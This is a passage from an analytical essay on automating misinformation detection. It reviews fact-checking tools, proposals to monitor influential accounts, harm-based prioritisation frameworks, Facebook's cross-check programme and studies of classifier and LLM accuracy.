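A larger group, 22%, wanted to automate the work of fact-checkers completely. Another 18% wanted to help journalists or members of the public write fact-checks, and smaller shares wanted to help readers assess what they read or keep sources such as Wikipedia accurate. But 56% of the papers were vague about at least one intended use. Many said that their system would identify misinformation without explaining what anyone would do with it afterwards. (A paper could have several aims, so the percentages overlap.)

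Most researchers hadn't discussed automated moderation, so the 4% figure doesn't show that they had considered and rejected it. It does mean that a company can't assume a published classifier was designed for moderation, let alone tested for it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found cited support for the effectiveness of only 18% of the clearly described uses. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included a search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is most of what fact-checkers do.

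Professional fact-checkers have been sceptical of tools that just give a claim a truth score. They have asked for help with monitoring the media, finding claims and retrieving evidence. The sampled papers are fairly old, because newer work has had less time to collect citations, so these percentages are weak evidence about recent systems that use LLMs.

### People make mistakes too

One reply is that human judgement has the same faults. People wrote the labels, disagreed on half of Facebook's flagged articles and got the laboratory-leak claim wrong. A reviewer who follows a company's definition of misinformation also relies on other people's choices.

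This reply shows that human verdicts are not neutral or reliably correct. But if experts disagree about a claim, a model has no single correct label to learn, and its single score hides the disagreement. A platform that asks three people can see when they disagree, and may add context to the post instead of removing it.

Human judgement may also cost less than professional fact-checking. Allen and colleagues asked ordinary Americans to rate the same 207 articles from only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a politically balanced group of about a dozen people agreed with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Larger groups did well on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed and noticeably worse on the rest.

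Volunteers' verdicts are often similar to professionals' too. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that when Community Notes contributors and users who cited professional fact-checks assessed the same posts, their majority verdicts agreed 80% of the time. They agreed more often about misleading posts than about posts that weren't misleading. These results support using people to judge claims from scratch, but they don't show whether reviewers notice a machine's mistakes after it has given an answer.

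### Many false claims are clear-cut

The studies of fact-checkers suggest that competent people will nearly always reach the same verdict on claims like "baking soda cures cancer". Such claims don't need a panel of experts, and another person's judgement seems unlikely to add anything.

Clear-cut claims are hard to identify before anyone has checked them. Allen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell in advance which articles fact-checkers will agree on. A classifier's confidence isn't a reliable guide, because a model trained on two labels can assign high confidence to a claim that experts would call half true.

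Judging what is false is hardest with new claims, which usually have no published verdict yet. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, researchers needed verdicts on articles that had just come out, so they hired six professional fact-checkers at $10 an article to assess them within a day or so. People can therefore judge new material fairly quickly if someone pays them, though not in the first few minutes.

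A post can be hard to classify even when the claim in it is clear-cut. The doctor quoting the baking soda claim is not spreading misinformation, so software has to identify how the post uses the claim as well as whether the claim is false.

### LLMs that look up evidence

The argument about labels applies best to the older kind of classifier. An LLM with search relies less on a claim's wording and can pick up a changed verdict without retraining, which removes much of the objection about outdated labels. It can also return "not enough information", which is not one of Nielsen and McConville's two labels.

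Retrieving evidence doesn't remove the need to judge it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that a system may retrieve many documents that all rely on the same source, so that repetition looks like confirmation. A model searching for the laboratory-leak claim in mid-2020 would probably have found many articles dismissing it. A person would have found the same articles, but a good fact-checker is supposed to ask where the information in each one came from. An LLM could be instructed to do this too, so the weakness may not be permanent.

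Deciding what counts as false is harder to hand over to software. Wilde and colleagues built an LLM judge that could search the web, and it was more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it rejected one. A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had labelled false and experts had labelled true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One claim, for instance, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force.

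So a machine can sometimes read more carefully than an expert. But someone who writes "all" instead of "most" has made a small error, and a platform that removed every such post would remove a great deal of ordinary conversation. People have to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate, because that depends on what they want the rule to achieve, which evidence about Iran's missiles cannot settle. An LLM with good evidence may then be able to apply the rule to clear cases. The case for having people judge individual posts is therefore strongest where the evidence is unsettled or where careful people would disagree about whether a post breaks the rule.

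## The case for using classifiers only as aids on influential accounts

People cannot judge every post, so a system that relies on human verdicts needs a way to choose which posts they review. One proposal is to focus on high-influence accounts, such as those of institutions, celebrities and politicians. Software would monitor these accounts and pick out claims that seem worth checking. A person would then decide whether each claim is false and what to do about it. The software would never remove, demote or label a post by itself.

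The proposal limits whose posts the software examines and what the software may do. Some writers prefer to limit which claims it considers, for example to those that could get someone hurt. A platform can adopt any of these limits without the others. It could check only politicians' posts and still let software label them automatically, or it could scan everyone's posts and leave every decision to people. Limiting whose posts the software examines mainly saves effort, while limiting what it may do is meant to keep its mistakes from affecting anyone.

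### How much of the audience prominent accounts have

Public figures seem to make a minority of false claims but attract most of the attention. *Types, Sources, and Claims of COVID-19 Misinformation* (Brennen, Simon and colleagues, 2020) examined 225 claims from the first three months of 2020 that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Politicians, celebrities and other prominent people made 20% of the claims, but those claims drew 69% of the social media engagement. The sample probably over-represents famous speakers, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that many people have already seen. It also leaves out private messages.

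Supporters of the proposal could also cite research on "supersharers", the few accounts that share most of the links to fake news sites, although a list of politicians and celebrities would probably miss nearly all of them. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 American voters with Twitter accounts during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake news. These supersharers reached about 5% of the registered voters on the platform. They were disproportionately older people, women and Republicans, and they seemed to retweet by hand.

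Studies like this count links to websites with a record of publishing false stories, rather than false claims. *Detecting Misinformation* (Wirtschafter, Batista Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tried both approaches on posts by 945 Brazilian politicians. Counting links to suspect websites flagged 38,695 posts. Comparing the text of posts with rumours that fact-checkers had debunked, and then having people read the matches, identified 421. Only 19 posts were on both lists. Of the 139 posts with suspect links that the researchers examined, only eight contained stories that fact-checkers had looked at. So the supersharer figures describe who spreads material from unreliable websites, much of which may be partisan without being false.

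Authority can make a false claim more effective as well as more visible. Thwaites and Watkins (2023), in *The Future of Fact-Checking*, point out that a claim's exposure usually depends on how authoritative its source seems. Their example is Donald Trump's false story about the 2020 election, which led people who trusted him to donate over $250 million to "Stop the Steal" legal funds. An unknown user telling the same story could hardly have raised that much.

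### Few enough posts to review

The Brazilian study also gives a good idea of the workload. The politicians published just over 4 million posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, or about 3,700 a day in total. TikTok users publish that many in about a second.

Wirtschafter and colleagues used software to narrow down the posts, then gave the rest to people:

1. A classifier scored every post for its resemblance to 4,050 debunked rumours, as opposed to ordinary political posts. It gave 423,191 posts a score of at least 0.9.
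2. A second program compared the wording of those posts with each rumour and kept about 4,100 that were fairly similar to one.
3. Two Portuguese-speaking reviewers read each remaining post. A third settled their disagreements and confirmed every post that both had marked as false.

Over three years, the reviewers had fewer than four posts a day to read, and about one in ten contained a false story. Many of the others merely resembled a rumour, and some may have been refuting one. If the software had removed everything that reached the reviewers, roughly nine in ten removals would have been mistakes, though a platform that planned to act automatically would have chosen a stricter setting.

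This is a favourable case, because the software only had to find repeats of known rumours. A tool that also looked for new claims would produce a longer list. Even so, the 423,191 posts from the first step average fewer than 400 a day. A small team could skim that many, though it couldn't research them all.

The researchers found that a typical post with a false story got about ten times as many reactions as a typical post without one. But false posts were rare. About 1% of posts were flagged by any of the study's methods, and these received 1.4% of all engagement with these politicians. Without software to filter posts first, reviewers watching prominent accounts would therefore spend most of their time on acceptable posts.

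### Tools that already work this way

Several fact-checking organisations use software much as the proposal describes. In 2022 the Spanish organisation Newtral used a tool called ClaimHunter to follow 400 politicians' Twitter accounts. It collected their new tweets, used a language model to pick out factual statements and sent these to Newtral's fact-checkers as alerts. The fact-checkers reviewed the alerts, and Newtral used their responses to train the model further.

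*What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) quotes Rubén Míguez, Newtral's chief technology officer: "We are saving 90% time in political monitoring". This figure is the company's estimate for its own tool and covers only the time spent looking for claims, so the saving on a whole fact-check would be much smaller.

Staff from Newtral and the broadcaster ABC Australia later built a prototype to catch politicians repeating claims that fact-checkers had already examined. *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps*, by McKeon, Larraz and colleagues, describes testing it on tweets from all sitting politicians in Spain and Australia.

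Newtral still fact-checks politicians daily, and its engineers are still automating the work, according to Newtral's *Report September 2025* (2025). The report doesn't mention ClaimHunter, so it is unclear whether Newtral still uses the tool in its earlier form.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, monitors a wider range of sources, including newspapers, television, podcasts, social media and parliamentary records. Users choose which sources to follow. Full Fact says its tools process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. One model labels the kinds of claim in each sentence and discards sentences that nobody can check, such as predictions, leaving tens of thousands. The software sorts these by topic and ranks them by check-worthiness, and fact-checkers choose from the top of the list.

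Full Fact does not let its models decide whether a claim is true, because its staff think no model can do so reliably. "We never ask it 'Is this claim true?'" they write in *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). Their reason has become weaker as LLMs have become better at finding and weighing evidence. The software also influences what gets checked, because it ranks claims for fact-checkers. They can correct the mistake when it ranks a claim too highly, but will probably never see a harmful claim that it ranks 20,000th.

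In early 2025 over 40 organisations in 30 countries were using Full Fact's tools. Google then ended its support for the charity, which had made up over £1 million of its £2.9 million income in 2024. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Full Fact cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, but kept the rights to the tools and is still developing them. More than 25 Arab organisations had used the tools in 2024 and lost access after the cuts, according to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, so fewer organisations may use them now. The International Fact-Checking Network reported that Full Fact was offering the tools to American newsrooms before the 2026 midterm elections.

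### Limiting automation to high-stakes claims

Thwaites and Watkins would limit automated moderation by type of claim rather than by speaker. They want software to flag or remove misinformation with little human involvement, but only in categories that someone has judged high-stakes.

Thwaites and Watkins base their case on the posts that software leaves unflagged. If a platform's software were almost perfect, users could reasonably believe any unflagged post and would have little reason to think about why it was true. Thwaites and Watkins imagine a woman who believes that a Covid-19 vaccine is safe only because a tweet that said so wasn't flagged. On her way to be vaccinated, she meets a protester who tells her that the vaccine contains poison. She has no answer and may give up a true belief. The argument comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that people need to know the case for their beliefs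 to defend them.

If the software checks only some kinds of claim, and users aren't sure which, they can't treat a missing flag as a sign of truth. Thwaites and Watkins also want each flag to come with the evidence behind it, so that readers can judge it for themselves.

This solution depends on users being uncertain about what the software covers, which conflicts with the openness that Thwaites and Watkins recommend elsewhere in the essay. If a platform announced that it checked claims about vaccines, users could start trusting unflagged vaccine claims again, and misplaced trust in those claims could do the most damage.

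Thwaites and Watkins themselves raise a different objection, that somebody has to define check-worthiness. If developers define it as whatever the public would like to know, the software might rank rumours about film stars above false claims that stir up hatred of a racial group. Thwaites and Watkins suggest publishing the training data so that outsiders can look for bias. They accept that outsiders won't always find it, and hope that further research will help.

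Limiting classifiers to certain speakers avoids part of this difficulty, because a list of members of parliament is easier to defend than a definition of "high-stakes". But it can direct attention towards film stars, since celebrities are on the list simply because they are famous.

### Choosing claims by the harm they could do

Researchers have tried to make "high-stakes" more precise. Sehat and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a harm*, interviewed 23 fact-checkers in several countries. All of them gave priority to claims that could lead to physical harm, but few had a systematic way of choosing what to check. The researchers drew on these interviews and earlier work to write a questionnaire called FABLE, which covers five features of a claim:

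- **F**ragmentation: whether it could weaken trust between people or in institutions over time
- **A**ctionability: whether it encourages people to do something directly harmful
- **B**elievability: how convincing it is to a particular community
- **L**ikelihood of spread: how many people and places it could reach
- **E**xploitativeness: whether it plays on fear or targets vulnerable people

Cunliffe-Jones (2026) proposes a shorter model in *Fact-checking what matters*. He based it on 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and compared false claims that had caused harm with similar ones that hadn't. Reviewers ask whether a claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motivation to act on it. There must also be evidence that claims of this kind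 have caused such harm before.

Suppose someone with 300 followers posts "Drinking baking soda cures cancer" in a group for cancer patients. The post would be a high priority. The claim clearly gives a false understanding, and "enough people" could mean one, since a single patient who believes it could be harmed. The reviewer would look for signs of belief in the replies or, if there were none, consider things like how simple and familiar the claim is and how much emotion it arouses. Most people have baking soda or can easily buy it, and a frightened patient has a strong motive to try it, perhaps instead of treatment. As evidence of past harm, the reviewer could point to a study that Cunliffe-Jones cites, which found that HIV patients in Tanzania who sought a healer's cure were less likely to keep taking their medicine.

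Suppose a president falsely boasts of having won a prize. Millions may believe it, but it is hard to see how that would lead any of them to cause measurable injury. Under Cunliffe-Jones's model, such a claim adds very slightly to general distrust and does no specific harm. A reviewer who followed the model would deal with the baking soda post first, while one who watched only influential accounts would see the boast but miss the post.

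FABLE gives a less definite answer. Its main questions about actionability concern explicit calls to action, arrangements such as dates and times, and details that identify a person. The baking soda claim contains none of these, although it exploits fear. The speaker's fame matters too, because some questions are about followers and reach. Sehat and colleagues deliberately don't combine the answers into one score. They argue that people have to decide, for instance, whether physical harm matters more than psychological harm, though software could help estimate how far a claim will spread.

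Neither model has much evidence behind it yet. Four experts reviewed FABLE, but Sehat and colleagues say that this review is not a robust validation. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried Cunliffe-Jones's model since 2024, and researchers who studied one trial concluded that the model could help focus limited resources. Cunliffe-Jones says that different users may still apply it inconsistently, and that independent researchers need to compare its predictions with what happens.

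These systems and proposals differ on all three limits:

| | Whose posts | Which claims | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence proposal | Institutions, celebrities, politicians | Any that seem worth checking | Alert a person |
| ClaimHunter in 2022 | 400 politicians | Factual statements | Alert a person |
| Full Fact's tools | Sources that users choose | The most check-worthy | Rank claims for a person |
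| Thwaites and Watkins | Anyone's | High-stakes | Flag or remove posts |
| Sehat and colleagues; Cunliffe-Jones | Anyone's | The most harmful | Help a person choose, if they use software at all |

### False claims that start with small accounts

Newtral's experience counts against watching only prominent accounts. It began by looking for false claims in political debate, then found that many were coming from social media instead. After the floods in Valencia in October 2024, false stories spread so widely on the messaging service Telegram that Newtral's fact-checkers could deal with only some of them. JournalismAI's *Newtral* describes FactFlow AI, the tool Newtral built in response, which looks for suspicious channels and messages on Telegram.

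Prominent people are often the subjects of false claims made by others. Between the start of 2025 and April, Full Fact published 17 fact-checks of claims about politicians, including fake posts that imitated them. One post said that British MPs were getting a 28% pay rise, when the figure was 2.8%. Software that monitored only politicians' real accounts would have missed all of these claims.

Supporters can reply that a claim from a small account usually does little harm until somebody prominent repeats it, and that the software would detect it then. Some fact-checkers told Sehat and colleagues that they would hold off on claims with little reach, because a fact-check would publicise them further. But waiting is risky when a claim can cause harm even if only a few people act on it. One man attacked a pizza restaurant in Washington because he believed the "Pizzagate" story about a paedophile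 ring there. An Indian fact-checker told Sehat and colleagues that a simple rumour about child kidnapping had led to several deaths.

A better version of the proposal would measure the influence of the post as well as the account. Reviewers would watch a fixed list of accounts and also see any post whose audience was growing unusually fast. The number of posts to check would stay manageable if the platform set a high enough threshold for growth. Platforms could do this more easily than outside fact-checkers, because they can see how each post is spreading. On encrypted messaging services, fact-checkers find it hard to tell how widely a claim has spread.

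### Who chooses the accounts to watch

Choosing the accounts would itself cause a political dispute. A party whose members received more fact-checks would say that the list or the software was biased, and it could say so even if its members had made more false claims.

The number of politicians flagged also depends on the method. In Brazil, comparing posts with debunked rumours identified 146 politicians who had shared something false at least once, while counting suspect links identified 478. A platform that published either result would be making a claim about which politicians are unreliable, and the two methods give different results for hundreds of them.

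A simple rule for which accounts to include would help. McKeon and colleagues included every sitting politician, which meant nobody had to choose between parties. There is no equivalent list of celebrities, so a platform would probably have to use follower counts.

Institutions are harder to check because fact-checkers use statements from health authorities and statistical agencies as evidence. If a health authority is wrong, software that compares its posts with official guidance will find that they agree. A person might notice the error by reading the underlying research, so the problem supports using human judgement, though it also complicates the proposal.

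No list of influential accounts would satisfy everyone. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, told Tobitt that some politicians now treat fact-checking as a limit on free speech. Meta already faces accusations of political bias over accounts it took down in 2026. Under the proposal, at least, a mistake by the software would waste some of a reviewer's time but would not restrict a politician's account.

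### Platforms have spared prominent users

The proposal asks platforms to give the closest scrutiny to influential users, whom they have often treated most leniently. Filippo Menczer, a computer scientist who studies online deception, says in the Pulitzer Center's *How To Mitigate Misinformation* (2023) that well-known and even verified users spread a lot of misinformation. He thinks platforms are reluctant to act because these users' large followings bring in advertising money.

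In 2016, Facebook, now part of Meta, started paying outside organisations to check posts, but it exempted politicians. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, said in a September 2019 speech that Facebook shouldn't referee political debate, so it would not send politicians' own statements to fact-checkers and would generally leave them up even if they broke other rules. The exemption did not cover links, photos or videos that fact-checkers had already debunked. In October 2019, Facebook refused to remove a Trump campaign advertisement that made false claims about Joe Biden and Ukraine.

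In 2021 Facebook stopped assuming that politicians' rule-breaking posts were newsworthy enough to stay up, but it continued to exempt politicians, including candidates, from fact-checking. Fact-checkers could still publish articles about politicians' statements, but they couldn't get Facebook to label those statements. Meta has since ended its American fact-checking programme, although it still pays fact-checkers in other countries.

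Facebook's cross-check programme gave prominent users extra review before enforcing rules against them, to avoid embarrassing mistakes. Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All*, reported from internal documents that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had exempted some of them from enforcement completely and let others leave rule-breaking posts up pending a review that often never came. In 2020 people viewed such posts at least 16.4 billion times before Facebook removed them.

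Those figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking. In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and tens of millions of people could see them before Facebook removed them. But the exempted accounts also shared misinformation, including a claim that vaccines are deadly, which fact-checkers had rated false.

In December 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, published an assessment of Meta's cross-check programme. Reviews took more than five days on average, and the board thought the programme served Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights. Meta accepted most of the board's recommendations at least in part, but refused to mark the protected accounts publicly.

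Facebook's cross-check programme was similar in design to this proposal. Software flagged posts by influential people, and Facebook took no action until a person had decided. It failed because it had too few reviewers and no firm deadline, and because posts stayed up and kept spreading while they awaited review. Outside organisations such as Newtral and Full Fact can fact-check politicians without a platform's permission, which avoids some of these problems. But they can't slow a post's spread themselves, and Full Fact takes some of its funding from a platform. It received £353,475 from Meta in 2024.

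A platform that adopted the proposal would need a deadline for each review and a rule for how to handle posts awaiting review. It could keep a celebrity's fast-spreading health claim out of its recommendations in the meantime, as TikTok does with some videos. But a person would have to approve even that temporary limit, so the platform would need reviewers on duty at all hours.

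## How accurate classifiers are on content they were not built on

In research papers, misinformation classifiers often look accurate enough to use without human review. Xiao and Mayer surveyed 248 papers published between 2009 and 2024. Of the papers that gave performance figures, about 70% reported over 80% accuracy on at least one task, and some reported near-perfect scores.

In October 2023, Twitter's former head of trust and safety wrote that detecting misinformation automatically on a large scale was still hard, and that no available solution worked across different kinds of content.

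The disagreement comes mostly from how researchers test their classifiers. They usually train on one part of a dataset and test on the other, so the test posts come from the same sources and period as the training posts and often concern the same events. Platforms need classifiers that work on future posts. According to Xiao and Mayer, researchers tested fewer than 10% of the methods on up-to-date data and fewer than 5% in real time. The few real-time tests showed steep drops in performance.

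### Three classifiers tested again

Xiao and Mayer obtained the code and data for three well-cited classifiers, one each for news articles, Reddit accounts and whole websites. They reproduced the published results for all three, but could run only the article classifier on new material.

In 2021, Nasir and others published a neural network that classifies news articles as true or false. It learned from 45,000 articles, half of them true and half false, and scored 99.5% on that collection. On a second collection, of 804 articles about the war in Syria, it scored 52.1%, about what guessing would achieve.

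All the true articles in the training collection came from the news agency Reuters, so the network might have learned to recognise Reuters' house style rather than to tell true articles from false ones. To test this, Xiao and Mayer collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times. The network correctly labelled 72.7% of the Reuters articles and 67.3% of the New York Times articles as true. The researchers then falsified half of each set by changing names, reversing the meaning of verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style. Accuracy fell to 50.7% on the Reuters set and 49.2% on the New York Times set.

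In the New York Times set, the network labelled about 74% of the falsified articles as true. In the Reuters set, it labelled almost every article as false, including all the genuine ones. The Reuters result is hard to reconcile with the network's score of 72.7% on the original Reuters articles, and a network that associated Reuters' style with truth would be expected to do the opposite. The evidence that the network couldn't tell true articles from altered ones is therefore stronger than the evidence about why.

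The test was also demanding, because a person who read the altered articles without looking anything up would have missed many of the changes. But people who spread misinformation do alter true stories, and a classifier that examines only the wording has nothing to compare the altered versions with.

Saeed and others built the Reddit classifier, TrollMagnifier, in 2022. They trained it on accounts that Reddit had identified as Russian trolls, using six statistics about how an account interacted with those trolls. Xiao and Mayer found that only one of these statistics, how often an account commented on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave more than 60% accuracy by itself. Most of the others did no better than chance. TrollMagnifier therefore mainly finds accounts that join the same discussions as known trolls, which ordinary users do too. It also needs a new list of known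 trolls for each campaign.

The website classifier, which Baly and others published in 2018, rated 1,066 news websites for reliability and political bias. It combined each site's articles with information such as its web traffic, social media accounts and Wikipedia page. When Xiao and Mayer removed these sources one at a time, text from the articles and Wikipedia pages alone did about as well as all the sources together on 11 of 12 test sets. The system was in effect a text classifier, so it may share the article classifier's weaknesses. Xiao and Mayer couldn't test it on current websites because the code for collecting the information was missing.

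The fall from 99.5% to about 50% comes from a single system, so other classifiers may lose less. The other two replications show what the classifiers relied on, but not how much accuracy they would lose on new content.

### Why high scores didn't carry over

One cause is old data. About half of the claim classifiers in the survey used PolitiFact's ratings or LIAR, a collection of those ratings published in 2017. Because LIAR predates the pandemic, a vocabulary learned from it doesn't include the word "Covid".

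Many classifiers were also trained on articles about only one or two events. In 42% of the papers on news articles, the researchers chose events such as the 2016 American election or the Boston Marathon bombing, trained a classifier on some of the articles about them and tested it on other articles about the same events. To use this method on a new event, somebody would first have to collect and label articles about it, so the classifier would not be ready while the event was still new.

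Another problem is leakage, where the data contains clues to the right answer that wouldn't be available in real use. Some datasets, for instance, include a credibility score for each speaker. One team trained a website classifier on a list in which only 34% of the misinformation sites were still active, while all the genuine news sites were. The classifier could have scored well by learning to recognise inactive sites.

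These faults all let a classifier succeed without checking any facts. Xiao and Mayer found that very few of the systems checked facts. All the article classifiers relied on indirect signals, such as emotional wording or similarity to known rumours. People who want to evade a classifier can often work out which signals it uses and avoid them. Ordinary test scores don't account for this.

The survey covered only English text, and it mostly excluded LLMs because outsiders can't inspect how the commercial ones work. LLMs avoid some of these problems. They are trained on text about a huge range of subjects, so nobody has to build a labelled dataset for each new event. But their training data also ends at some date, and unless they can look things up, they have no information about later events.

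### LLMs compared with people

Meta's claim that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people covers rule-breaking in general. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, compared people and LLMs on misinformation specifically. They took about 60 posts from MuMiN, the dataset that Nielsen and McConville built from fact-checkers' verdicts, and gave them to students at the University of Bristol and to four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024:

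| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of students | 70.1% | 72.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 84.4% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 76.9% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 81.3% | 59.1% |

The paper concludes that people did slightly better than the best model. However, it also reports that GPT-4 Turbo was 72.1% accurate when told to reason step by step, making it more accurate than the students.

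The comparison is weak evidence. The researchers chose the 18 students on the panel from a group of 25, partly because their answers had matched the fact-checkers' labels. When the researchers sorted the annotators into three groups, the groups' accuracy ranged from 39% to 71%. Most of the test posts were misinformation. The paper reports 88%, but its precision and recall figures imply about 72%. Even at 72%, a program that called every post misinformation would have beaten the panel. The scores also imply that both the panel and GPT-4 Turbo flagged most of the factual posts, so neither was accurate enough to be trusted to remove posts. Much stronger models have since replaced all four models tested, so these results are a poor guide to what software can do now.

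### Posts about cancer

In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on posts from Reddit communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Two cancer specialists labelled 400 posts, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. The researchers gave 390 of these posts to 21 LLMs running without search.

The researchers chose two models for further use, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash. Both caught about 98% of the misinformation (a true-positive rate, or recall, of 0.981). They also wrongly flagged about one in six acceptable posts (true-negative rates of 0.829 and 0.833).

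Newer models hardly improved on this. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the best overall F1 score, 0.896, while GPT-4o, first released two years earlier, scored 0.891. The researchers preferred GPT-4o partly because it cost less to run, and a platform with millions of posts to check would have the same reason to choose a cheaper model.

The lack of progress probably has something to do with how the researchers picked the posts. Misinformation was rare in these communities, so they first screened the posts with four other LLMs, then took 200 that all four had flagged and 200 that all four had passed. This left out most borderline cases and should have made the test easier. Yet the specialists found misinformation in only 161 of the 400 posts, so they judged that at least 39 of the 200 flagged posts were not misinformation. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 40 posts, probably much the same ones.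 If so, the models tend to flag the same kind of harmless post, and adding a second model would not help much. Requiring GPT-4o and Gemini to agree raised the true-negative rate only to 0.842.

The rate is much lower than one in six for ordinary posts. GPT-4o flagged only 2.2% of the other 133,813 posts. Most acceptable posts in a cancer forum are nothing like misinformation, and a model passes them easily.

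On this larger set, the two models often flagged different posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680, but only 1,730 were on both lists, about 35% of all flagged posts. Two classifiers with almost identical test scores can therefore produce quite different lists of posts to remove.

The difficult posts were often questions or personal stories. For example, the two specialists disagreed about a post in which a user asked whether soaking in Epsom salts might help an inflamed prostate and whether anyone had tried it. Models also did poorly at rating how risky a piece of misinformation was. The best F1 was 0.40, and the specialists' agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance. Software that can recognise false claims about cancer may still be of little use for deciding which are the most dangerous.

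### News and users' own posts

Many test collections contain a lot of news material, which is more polished than most people's writing. Belanger (2026), in *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, measured how much difference this makes. She collected 516 claims from news content and 516 from users' own posts, mainly on the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social. The claims covered health, politics and war, and half of each set were false. She then tested six open LLMs that could run on a desktop computer, without giving them access to search.

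The models generally did worse on users' posts than on news content. For health claims, Belanger estimated that seeing a few labelled examples raised the models' accuracy from 75.8% to 87.7% on news content and from 69.9% to 76.9% on users' posts.

The size of the gap depended on the subject, and users' posts weren't always harder. Belanger also trained three smaller classifiers of the older type, and on political claims these scored 81.2% on users' posts and 74.8% on news. Accuracy depended far more on the particular claim than on the choice of LLM. Some claims were hard for nearly all the models, so a platform that switched between these models would still have trouble with many of the same posts.

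Overall, the trained classifiers were right about 80% of the time and the LLMs without examples about 69%. This gap may not mean that the older approach is better, because the classifiers, unlike the LLMs, were trained on 70% of Belanger's own collection and then tested on the rest, which covered the same topics. Xiao and Mayer warn about this kind of test.

Belanger left out claims that fact-checkers had rated "mostly true" or mixed, because she needed a definite answer for each one. A platform can't leave such posts out, so its results would probably be worse.

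### What web search adds

Search makes a large difference to accuracy on recent claims. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) built a test from Community Notes that X published on posts during 2025. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and notes into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance, in five languages. The researchers kept the latest 3,578 for testing. The scores below are F1 out of 100, averaged over true and false claims.

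| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

GPT-5-nano's first score is about what a program would get by calling every claim true. With search, it scored higher than any model in the study did without search. Reasoning was much less dependable, since a model that lacks the relevant facts can't reliably work them out by thinking for longer. It raised Grok's score a great deal, but it slightly lowered Gemini's and reduced the score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, from 65.7 to 61.2.

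These results are more encouraging than those of DeVerna and colleagues, who found in 2025 that search helped only moderately. Some of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues asked only for true or false instead of one of PolitiFact's six ratings. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was right nearly 70% of the time when choosing between true and false, but its accuracy for individual ratings on the six-point scale ranged from 10% to 47%.

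Still, scores for models from 2023 and 2024 that answered from memory are a poor guide to how a current model with search would perform. Even the scores in the table are probably lower than the best current systems would get, because GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small, cheap models and their makers have already released newer versions of both lines.

The labels also limit how high a model can score. When the researchers independently checked a sample of claims, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels. The disagreements included disputed questions such as the status of Kashmir. A model that got every fact right would still lose marks, so Grok's 83.8 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

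In other ways the test was easier than a platform's job. GPT-5.5 had rewritten each claim to include the names, dates and places needed to check it, which real posts often leave out. The researchers also excluded claims that depended on a picture. Every claim came from a post with a published note, so somebody had already found evidence about it. The models searched months later, after news articles and fact-checks had had time to appear.

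The models still had trouble finding the right source. They chose different kinds of sources from those that Community Notes contributors cited, and they did better when the researchers gave them the links from the notes. But a model with those links is no longer judging a new claim entirely by itself.

### The first hours of a news story

LLMs are much weaker on events that happened after their training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed since February 2026. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 questions correctly. The questions were open-ended, so it couldn't get half of them right by guessing, as it could with true-or-false questions. Models with search don't always use the evidence available to them, which is the paper's main subject.

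Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how well a model judges claims when it has no facts to use. They gave GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, 40 true claims about later events and 240 false ones that GPT-4o had written. The model, answering as a simulated American adult, rated how believable each claim was. It rated a true claim above a false one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

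When the researchers then briefed the model on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy, the figure rose to about 81%. In a separate experiment, people who read the same briefing scored 80%, compared with 76% for people who didn't.

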